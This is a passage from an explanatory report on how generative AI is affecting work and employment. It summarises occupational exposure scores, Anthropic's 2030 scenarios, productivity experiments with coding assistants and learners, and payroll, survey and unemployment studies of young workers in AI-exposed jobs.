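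Workers in jobs with low exposure scores can still lose work because of AI. The ILO's *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026) gives the example of typewriter mechanics, who lost their work when offices stopped using typewriters, although no machine had taken over the repairs. Workers can also face more competition from people who leave exposed occupations. If accounting firms cut staff, for example, former accountants may apply for jobs in compliance and office administration.

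The ILO brief compares several exposure scores by their correlation with wages, on a scale from −1 to 1. Frey and Osborne's score, published before generative AI, has a correlation of −0.56, so lower-paid occupations tend to be rated as more exposed. They relied on experts who expected machines to remain unable to do creative and social work. The scores by Eloundou and colleagues and by Felten and colleagues have correlations of 0.42 and 0.54, so higher-paid occupations tend to be rated as more exposed. The newer scores mostly rate business, finance and computing as highly exposed.

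Agreement between exposure scores on broad groups of occupations may be enough for some purposes. For example, the American think tank EIG (2025) got similar labour market results with five scores from four papers. Deciding which occupations should get help requires closer agreement. Yin and Ogut found that if a hypothetical $10 billion retraining programme used a ranking based on raw usage data, 39% of the money would go to occupations not classed as exposed under a ranking adjusted to the workforce.

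### Amodei's warning and Anthropic's scenarios

Forecasts of job losses need further assumptions about how quickly companies adopt AI and how customers respond. Earlier forecasts give little reason for confidence. Massenkoff and McCrory cite a well-known estimate that a quarter of US jobs could move abroad, but a decade later employment in most of those jobs was still growing at a healthy rate. The US government's projections usually get the direction of change right, but have been little more accurate than extending past trends.

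In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise US unemployment to between 10% and 20%. He assumed that AI would keep improving quickly and that companies would soon move from using it to help workers to using it to do their work.

More than a year later, in June 2026, unemployment was 4.2%, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's economist, Peter McCrory, had so far seen no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Amodei's emphasis has also shifted. He described people becoming ten times as productive by concentrating on the tenth of a job that AI left to them, an extreme form of Gans and Goldfarb's focus mechanism. A month later, he suggested that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

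Low unemployment in 2026 does not refute Amodei's warning, because the period he named runs until 2030, but it does make the early end of the range look wrong. The claim about entry-level jobs will be hard to check even in 2030, because Amodei did not define which jobs it covers. The unemployment rate could also exclude much of the damage, since young people who give up looking for work do not count as unemployed.

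In September 2026 Anthropic published three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030, based on a technical report by Korinek and colleagues. In the modest scenario, AI brings gradual gains comparable to the internet's. In the substantial scenario, AI performs half of all knowledge work by 2030, as Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* reports. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, unemployment would stay within its historical range even if AI doubled the normal rate of economic growth. That range is wide, since unemployment reached 10% in the recession of 2007–2009.

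The extreme scenario assumes faster adoption and AI systems that probably improve themselves. Annual economic growth reaches 15.4% by 2030, while employment in cognitive occupations falls 21.5% from its mid-2026 level. Unemployment rises to 11.9% overall and to 17.9% among people who started in those occupations. This is the only one of the three scenarios that clearly reaches the unemployment rates Amodei warned about, and it also involves unprecedented economic growth.

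Anthropic gives no probabilities for its scenarios, so no one can track their accuracy. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) notes that the scenarios also leave out recessions, including the possibility that laid-off workers spend less and cause further layoffs. This omission makes the job losses look smaller. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* adds that the model omits government responses, which could soften the job losses, and highly capable robots, which could extend them to physical work.

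### What economists and other forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed a wider group for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* between October 2025 and February 2026. The panel consisted of 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 unusually accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public.

The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but only a small decline in labour force participation, the share of adults who have or are looking for a job. In the full paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger and colleagues consider that decline consistent with demographic change. The median forecast for annual economic growth was 2.5%, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-term forecasts by government agencies and private forecasters.

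The panel also forecast labor force participation in 2050, which was 62.6% in 2025, for different speeds of AI progress. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* gives the forecasts as 59.2% with slow progress, 57.0% with moderate progress and 55.0% with rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Slow and rapid progress therefore differ by 4.2 percentage points, but the forecasts for rapid progress varied widely, with a tenth below 45.5%. Most economists expected employment of general office clerks and customer service clerks to fall by 2030, which fits the exposure scores.

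These forecasts cannot be checked yet, because their first target date is 2030. Labour force participation is also a loose measure of job loss, since a programmer who loses a job and looks for another is still in the labour force. A 2026 survey of economists by the job site Indeed will be easier to check, because it covers employment over the next year. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that 52% expected AI to reduce employment at least mildly in that time, 35% expected a net gain and 13% expected no effect.

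Much of the disagreement is about how fast organisations will change. Korinek, who leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, told NPR that AI will have no economic impact if nobody uses it, however capable it is (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact*, 2026). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of the effects. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and on open-ended work. They think companies and regulators would need time to rearrange work such as authorising drug refills, even after AI could do it well.

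Adoption so far has been closer to what Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect than to Anthropic's faster scenarios. The share of US work hours in which people use generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in mid-2026. At that pace it would reach only 12 or 13% by the end of 2030. The comparison with "half of all knowledge work" is rough, because the figures include physical jobs and leave out AI agents working unattended. Adoption could also speed up as agents improve. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would have overestimated how much institutions slow the change if companies handed whole assignments to AI within a year or two of it being able to do them reliably.

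## Experiments on workers who use AI

Forecasts of job losses usually start from an assumption about how much labour AI saves on each task. Experiments give the most direct evidence of that saving.

### Early trials with chatbots and code completion

In a 2023 experiment, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave short writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals and randomly offered half of them ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders scored their work 18% higher.

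Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had the assistant with those who did not yet have it. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more customer issues. New agents gained the most, possibly because the assistant passed on the best agents' methods.

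*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports that less skilled workers tended to gain the most from AI in experiments on writing, consulting and legal questions. In the consulting experiment, people with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, though AI can make consultants' work worse on tasks beyond its abilities. In a trial with small business owners in Kenya, by contrast, AI advice helped the more successful owners and hurt the others.

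*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports an early controlled trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. GitHub's researchers asked 95 developers to write a simple web server, and those with Copilot finished about 56% faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes this as the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it reviews, although it came from one two-hour exercise.

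Larger trials inside companies produced an estimate about half as large. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which Copilot raised output by 26%. Junior developers accounted for most of the gain, while senior developers who knew their code well sped up little or not at all.

### METR's trial with experienced programmers

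*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial for METR with 16 programmers who worked on open-source projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The programmers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years.

Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

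The company trials measured output mainly by counting pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. That count can rise if developers split the same work into smaller pull requests. METR avoided this problem by defining the tasks before random assignment and measuring how long they took.

Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

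Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, where they knew things about the project that the AI didn't. Becker and colleagues regard these as tentative explanations for the slowdown, because the trial was too small to test each one separately. They also say AI could save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code.

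The programmers' mistake about their own speed casts doubt on the many studies that ask workers how much time AI saves. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on coding assistants and found mostly positive results when studies relied on developers' opinions, but more neutral and negative results when they used objective measures. Those studies used 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, so their results are hard to combine.

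### Newer tools and the problem of finding a control group

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. By then many programmers were using AI agents. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both margins of error extend to a 9% increase in task time, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

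METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a pay cut to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Timing the tasks was also harder, because some programmers worked on something else while an agent ran.

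The estimated time savings are probably too small because programmers withheld some tasks from the experiment. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to help substantially. Nobody knows how much AI would have helped with the withheld tasks.

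Methods without a control group give much larger estimates of productivity gains. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI model to read 5,305 records of agent use by seven METR employees and estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. The estimates implied that the employees worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast on those tasks. METR's researcher treats this as a rough upper limit and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

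METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, asking separately about the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but put the increase in value at only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do, such as building an extra dashboard.

The trials suggest that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down in code they knew well, and that the tools of late 2025 probably sped them up. The trials don't provide a reliable estimate of the effect of the agents available in late 2026, which can do much more.

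### From written code to software that people use

Faster programming matters to customers only if the extra code reaches them. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. The developers chose when to adopt AI, so the researchers estimated its effect by matching each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier and comparing how their output changed.

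The table shows the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related code changes, and a release is a numbered version of a program that a developer publishes. Developers supervise some agents during a task and leave others to finish the task alone.

| Output per developer | Code completion | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
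| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

Each row adds up to the overall effect that Demirer and colleagues report, which is about 180% for commits, 50% for projects and 30% for releases. These totals are rougher than the separate figures because they combine developers who adopted different tools in different years.

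Some of the increase may come from developers adopting AI just as they became busier. As a check, the researchers looked at developers who started using Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting rise of about 23% in commits. That is far less than the 109% rise for supervised agents, but nearly two-thirds of the 36% rise for code completion.

The figures for releases are the least certain. They cover only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption. They also vary by tool, with releases rising by 29% among users of the agent Claude Code but hardly at all among users of GitHub's supervised agent or OpenAI's Codex. Counting releases also misses any increase in how much each one contains.

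Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a version of the weak-link model. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as reviewing changes, fitting them together and deciding whether a product is ready. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and the human work at the next stage stays the same, their model gives:

Increase at the next stage = (0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

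Doubling the amount of code raises output at the next three stages by 43%, 25% and 17%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the first of these stages by only 59%. The exponents correspond to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, half the value in the earlier example of code and decisions.

The researchers chose the numbers in the formula to fit the results for code completion, so its close fit to those results is not independent evidence for the model. Agents raised output at most of the middle stages by more than the formula predicts. This may be because they also help with those stages. Autonomous agents, for example, submit pull requests themselves. The gap between writing and releasing software could therefore narrow as AI takes over more of the later work.

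Other research points to extra work after the code is written. *The Customer Is the Builder* cites two studies. In one, an AI assistant brought more contributions to open-source projects but also more coordination. In the other, an early gain in speed came with a lasting rise in code complexity.

Even released software may find few users. According to Demirer and colleagues, the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings for each month's new apps in their first three months did not increase, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps and Chrome browser extensions did not grow either. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them. App stores exclude the software that companies build for their own use, where AI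 could be more valuable.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that, in an experiment in Alibaba's customer service, AI improved how agents dealt with customers but not how well they resolved the underlying problems.

### Do beginners still learn?

Several experiments suggest that AI slows training when people let it do the work for them, even if beginners gain the most from AI.

Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. The participants had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill programmers need when they check AI-written code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference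 that could be due to chance.

Participants who had the assistant write all the code finished fastest but averaged 39% on the quiz. Those who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, and those who had it write code and then asked it questions until they understood the code averaged 86%. These groups were small, and because participants chose their own approach, people who learn better may simply have been more likely to ask questions.

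In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to program a simple web game. Half could have an AI agent edit their code, while the rest had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The students with the agent built a more complete game in less time but understood their code much less well. When both groups then had to add features without the agent, the students who had used it did only slightly better, although they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. The agent's users still preferred it because it was quick and easy.

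The same problem arises outside programming. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems and let a random group use GPT-5 before taking it away without warning. In the better controlled of two experiments, with 585 participants, people who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, while the control group solved 77%. Among the AI users, those who had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Shen and Tamkin also cite a study in which consultants without technical training could do data science tasks with AI, but not after they lost access to it.

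AI can help people learn. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand, 2026), participants standing in for early-career workers taught themselves a technical subject, and access to AI raised their average performance. The gains were very uneven and depended on how well participants questioned the AI and checked its answers, rather than on their grades or prior knowledge. Giving participants maps of the main concepts made the results more equal.

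The experiments on programmers and on fractions tested people within minutes or hours of using AI, so they cannot show whether three years of working with it makes someone a weaker expert. But their results add to the training problem that Garicano and Ide describe, because an employer sees a beginner's extra output immediately, while gaps in the beginner's knowledge may appear only when the beginner has to find a serious fault alone.

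### Why these experiments cannot measure employment

Experiments compare people who already have a job or a place in the study. In the customer support study, for example, the company might have needed fewer recruits once its agents resolved more issues. The people it no longer hired would not have appeared in either group, so the comparison could not have detected a fall in junior hiring.

The experiments are also too short to capture most staffing changes. Some lasted less than an hour, and even METR's first trial took only a few months.

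The experiments compare programmers inside one company, so they also do not measure the effects of competition on prices and jobs. A software company whose programmers become 26% more productive can win customers from its rivals, but that advantage disappears once the rivals use the same tools. Prices may then fall, and the number of programming jobs will depend on how much more software customers buy.

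For the same reason, larger gains for beginners do not necessarily mean more jobs for them.

To measure AI's effect on employment experimentally, researchers would have to give AI to randomly chosen companies or regions, keep it from others, and count jobs for several years. That is hardly possible now that anyone can buy the tools. METR could not persuade some programmers to give them up for half their tasks.

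## Payroll, unemployment and survey records of whole labour markets

Without an experiment that covers whole companies or regions, economists have to rely on records of actual jobs. Payroll records can show that a group of employees has shrunk, and unemployment claims and household surveys show how many people are looking for work. AI's effect is hard to isolate in these records because interest rates, remote work and the technology industry also changed as generative AI spread.

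### The Stanford and ADP payroll study

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of these firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. It sorts occupations into fifths using Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of exposure to AI, then compares how employment in each fifth has changed since ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

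The researchers found no widespread job loss in their sample. Employment grew by about 6% overall, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. National statistics show slower growth, possibly because the sample leaves out firms that closed.

Young workers did much worse in exposed occupations. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of people aged 22 to 25 working in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three fifths rose by about 10%. The exposed group was therefore 19% smaller than it would have been had it grown at the same rate as the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gives a shortfall of 15% for July 2025.

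Only about half of this gap comes from a fall in employment in the exposed occupations. The rest comes from growth in less exposed ones. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by just 1.9%. Meng and Chen point out that workers who move from exposed to less exposed occupations widen such a gap, because they lower employment in one group and raise it in the other.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the figures every month, reports the same contrast within single occupations. Employment of the youngest software developers and customer service representatives has fallen substantially, while both occupations have added mid-career and late-career workers. AI can do little of the work of home health aides, and among them the youngest group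 has grown fastest.

The gap comes from hiring rates, which fell for young workers in occupations with little exposure but fell further in highly exposed ones. The rate at which young workers leave their jobs has also fallen since 2022, by at least as much in the highly exposed occupations as in the others. If companies were dismissing young staff to replace them with AI, that rate should have risen in the exposed occupations.

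Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used Anthropic's records of Claude conversations to separate automation use from complementary use. They measured both in standard deviations, the typical distance of an occupation from the average. For each additional standard deviation of automation use, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. Complementary use had no clear relationship with employment in that age group, but each additional standard deviation was associated with about 2 percentage points more employment growth among workers aged 41 to 49.

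Rising interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern, so it is the study's best evidence that AI is involved. Yin and Ogut reversed the sign of a similar result by changing which Claude records they used, which is a reason for caution. But the Stanford finding on automation held when the researchers switched to newer records that included business use.

One possible mechanism is that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, but this relationship was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for education.

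Pay has changed much less than employment. Base salaries, including starting salaries for young recruits, followed similar paths in occupations more and less exposed to AI. The records omit bonuses and company shares, which make up more of the pay in highly exposed jobs, so employers may have cut pay in ways the study could not detect.

### Education, remote work and interest rates

The 19% figure is a simple comparison of two groups. To test other explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the gap between the most and least exposed fifths while holding other characteristics of the occupations constant. The table gives the difference in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points. The first column is the main sample, which goes back further and can be compared with the years before the pandemic.

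| Characteristics held constant | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Accounting for education halves the gap in the main sample. When all three characteristics are included, the gap is 8 points and no longer statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 3, so the data are consistent with both the original gap and no gap. The estimate is imprecise partly because more exposed occupations tend to have a higher share of graduates. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has a graduate share above 35%, which leaves few similar occupations to compare.

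The larger estimate is more accurate if AI replaces what people learn at college, because holding education constant then removes part of AI's effect. The smaller estimate is more accurate if graduates face a weak market for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

The data partly support each view. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, those most exposed to AI lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, which a problem specific to graduates cannot explain. Among occupations where more than 70% have degrees, young people's employment fell by similar amounts regardless of exposure, which looks more like a general shortage of graduate jobs.

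Remote work could harm beginners because they learn less when experienced colleagues are elsewhere. Using online career profiles and job adverts, Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll records and still found the link. They also found slower employment growth for young workers in AI-exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Remote work therefore does not seem to explain the whole gap, though the two teams have not settled why their results differ.

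Accounting for interest rates barely changes the estimate, because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. This test is less conclusive than it looks in the table, because the sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data and mainly reflects goods-producing industries. It may therefore miss how the 2022 rate rises affected software companies and other office employers.

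In an earlier note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) compared young workers in more and less exposed occupations at the same firm in the same month. This comparison removes the effect of firm-wide hiring freezes, which affect both groups. Measured this way, the decline became significant only in 2024, and the researchers attribute the earlier decline at least partly to other causes. The gap between the groups had reached about 16% by October 2025. After the researchers improved their data for the August revision, the within-firm estimates still pointed to a decline but varied more depending on which firms were included.

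A fall in young workers' employment that starts in 2024 fits the spread of AI through workplaces better than one that starts in late 2022, when hardly any employer had reorganised work around AI. But if the fall did start in 2024, a chart that shows it beginning in the month of ChatGPT's release overstates AI's effect.

### Does the gap exist outside ADP's clients?

ADP's clients are larger than average, and their staff work in more exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their payroll results with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13 points relative to the least exposed in the payroll data. In the survey, the relative fall was only 2 points, which was within the margin of error.

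The payroll data and the survey agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where they show gaps of 23 and 21 points respectively. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where exposed occupations grew 25 points faster in the survey but 7 points slower in the payroll data. The Census Bureau's revised population weights account for part of this difference. The simplest interpretation is that the gap is real in office industries, but 19% is too high for the economy as a whole.

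Some young people may also have found similar jobs at small or new companies outside the sample. In that case, employment at ADP's clients would fall without an equal loss of jobs nationally.

The decline was steepest in the West, where employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by about 21%, compared with 7% in the South. It was also larger in states whose workers use Claude most. One would expect this if AI caused the decline, but many of the technology companies that hired heavily during the pandemic are in the same states.

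### A decline that began before ChatGPT

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, argue that conditions in these jobs worsened too early for generative AI to be the main cause. They estimated unemployment risk in each occupational group and state from the number of people claiming unemployment benefits relative to the number employed, using records from January 2015 to October 2025.

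Workers in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as computing, normally have a much lower risk of unemployment than workers in less exposed occupations, such as construction. From early 2022 that gap shrank sharply, and in some quarters between 2023 and 2025 it disappeared. The risk in exposed occupations began to rise months before ChatGPT's release and then levelled off, even though AI kept improving and more people used it.

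The change followed the federal funds rate, the main US policy interest rate, which the central bank began raising in March 2022. When Frank and colleagues left the interest rate out of their model, there appeared to be a large harmful effect on exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. When they included it, the effect was no longer significant and explained almost none of the variation in risk.

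This is a strong reason not to treat ChatGPT's release as the start of a natural experiment, but it is weaker evidence that interest rates were the cause. The rate rose steeply in 2022 and stayed well above its earlier level, so it would correlate with almost any lasting change that began that year, including the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

Unemployment claims also miss the group in which the Stanford study found the decline, because graduates who have never had a job usually cannot claim benefits. To include them, Frank and colleagues used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to compare each graduating class's share of new jobs in the most exposed occupations with its share of all new jobs. For example, if the class of 2022 took 10% of all jobs started in a given month but only 8% of the most exposed ones, its gap was −20%.

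The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed nearly the same path, taking a large share of AI-exposed jobs in their first months after graduation. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did significantly worse, and they started falling behind before ChatGPT's release. They were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs generally. Frank and colleagues conclude that the market for new graduates weakened broadly, with no sharp change when ChatGPT appeared.

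A further test used course syllabi. Graduates whose programmes covered more of the tasks that AI can do had slightly shorter job searches after ChatGPT's release than other graduates. If AI had made their skills worthless, their searches should have been longer. However, the syllabi date from 2017 or earlier, and students who choose such programmes may differ from others in ways the data do not record.

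Higher interest rates make growth more expensive to finance, which could reduce hiring at companies that depend on investors' money. The other leading explanation is that technology companies overhired as they expanded quickly during the pandemic. Adverts for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. Frank and colleagues also point to a tax change that took effect in 2022 and required American companies to spread the deduction of software developers' salaries over five years. Companies could therefore owe tax on money they had already paid to staff. Nobody has reliably measured the tax change's effect on employment, and the researchers do not claim that any one of these causes was decisive.

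In the Stanford study's payroll records, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by late 2022, before the period that the 19% figure covers. The other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a correction for overhiring should have stopped once the boom was undone. It might have continued if companies kept the people they hired in 2021 and so needed fewer beginners. But excluding computer occupations leaves the gap almost unchanged, and excluding technology firms, where overhiring was most visible, makes it only slightly smaller.

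Several other findings favour the earlier date. According to a Brookings review, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job adverts in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT, and that interest rates fit the timing better. Frank and colleagues cite similar results from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that adverts for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell at about the same rate. If AI were mainly replacing beginners, junior adverts should have fallen faster. Meng and Chen report that young workers in exposed occupations fell behind in a similar way after the recessions of 2001 and 2008.

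A general hiring slump can produce an employment gap between young workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Exposed occupations more often require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later. If hiring stops, a warehouse worker hired at 19 still counts as a young employee at 22, but someone who would have started as an analyst at 22 is missing from the count. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among people aged 18 to 21, so the difference in starting age cannot fully explain the gap.

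The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Both place the first deterioration before AI was common at work, and both find that education matters. They differ over the later period. Frank and colleagues' unemployment records end in October 2025 and their career histories end in December 2024, so these data cover little or none of the year in which the Stanford gap widened from 15% to 19%. Interest rates had begun to fall by then, so they are a poor explanation for the most recent decline.

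### Government records of hiring and job searches

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses government records that link employers to employees, so it doesn't rely on a single payroll company. It groups workers by industry and state instead of occupation. In the fifth of these groups most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries stayed stable. The pattern appears in most sectors.

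Again, fewer hires were the main cause, and the lost jobs have not come back. The hiring rate, which is hires divided by the number of young employees, had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because there were fewer young employees. An employer that used to hire 20 young people a year for a young workforce of 100, and now hires about 18 for a young workforce of 88, has the same hiring rate as before.

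Tucker estimates that unexpected changes in interest rates could account for at most a quarter of the employment decline, or about 3 of the 12 points. Some of the trends shifted around the start of the pandemic, but hiring of young workers, including replacements for people who had left, dropped abruptly when ChatGPT appeared.

Such an immediate drop is difficult to explain by AI doing the work, because companies had barely begun to use ChatGPT in early 2023. They may have hired less because they expected AI to improve, or something else that happened at the same time may have caused the drop. The studies also differ on when conditions began to worsen. Unemployment risk started rising in early 2022, hiring fell around the end of that year, and the within-firm gap became significant in 2024. These are different measures, but no single account of AI's spread fits all three dates.

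Kaymak (2026), in the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland paper *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing or leaving jobs at a faster rate. Longer searches may also explain part of the rise that Frank and colleagues measured, because they increase the number of people receiving benefits even if layoffs do not rise.

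*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses the state's unemployment insurance claims to track job losses related to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a related report by the same group as suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. That would be an exception to the national pattern, though California also has an unusually large technology industry.

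*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates in the most exposed subjects, and their earnings by 13%. Earnings fell partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. This is compatible with the stable salaries in the Stanford study, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop earns less than a programmer but does not lower the average salary of programmers.

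*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looked for a rise in unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when a new class enters the labour market. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with previous summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

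Fairlie and Wu's result is evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment. It does not rule out the losses in *Graduating into Disruption*, because graduates who settle for worse jobs are not unemployed. They also found some sign that unemployment was higher in occupations suited to remote work, so remote work remains a possible explanation.

### How much job loss could the null results hide?

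The best-known finding of no effect comes from the Budget Lab at Yale University, which publishes regular updates. Its first report, published with the Brookings Institution in October 2025, measured how quickly the share of workers in each occupation was changing. The researchers wrote in an article for Brookings that fewer people should be working in the occupations at greatest risk if AI were automating jobs on a large scale. They found no "discernible disruption" (Fortune, 2025). The shares were changing somewhat faster than in the past, but most of the shifts had started by 2021.

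The lab's update of 14 October 2026 similarly found no connection between measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). It also found that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed the arrival of AI.

This does not contradict the Stanford study, which also found no widespread job loss. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up about 7% of employment in the payroll sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths. A 19% shortfall in that exposed group amounts to roughly 0.8% of all employment, which a survey of the whole workforce could easily miss.

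Meng and Chen calculated how much displacement is still possible given such results. Workers report saving about 0.36 hours, or 22 minutes, for each hour they use AI. In an occupation where people use AI for 10% of their working hours, they therefore save about 3.6% of their time. If employers cut staff by the full amount of time saved, employment would fall by about 3.6%, a benchmark Meng and Chen call full conversion.

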